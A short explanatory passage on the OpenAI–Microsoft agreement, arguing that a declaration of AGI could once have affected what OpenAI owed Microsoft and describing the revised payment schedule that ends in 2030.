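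Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a company's declaration of AGI would have no practical consequences for anyone. This was not quite true at the time, because a declaration could have changed what OpenAI owed Microsoft. If the October terms had still applied when Astra came out, Brockman's belief that OpenAI had reached AGI might have started a dispute over a great deal of money. The companies said they changed the agreement to make it simpler and more predictable. The new payment schedule is more predictable because it ends in 2030 rather than when a panel recognises AGI.
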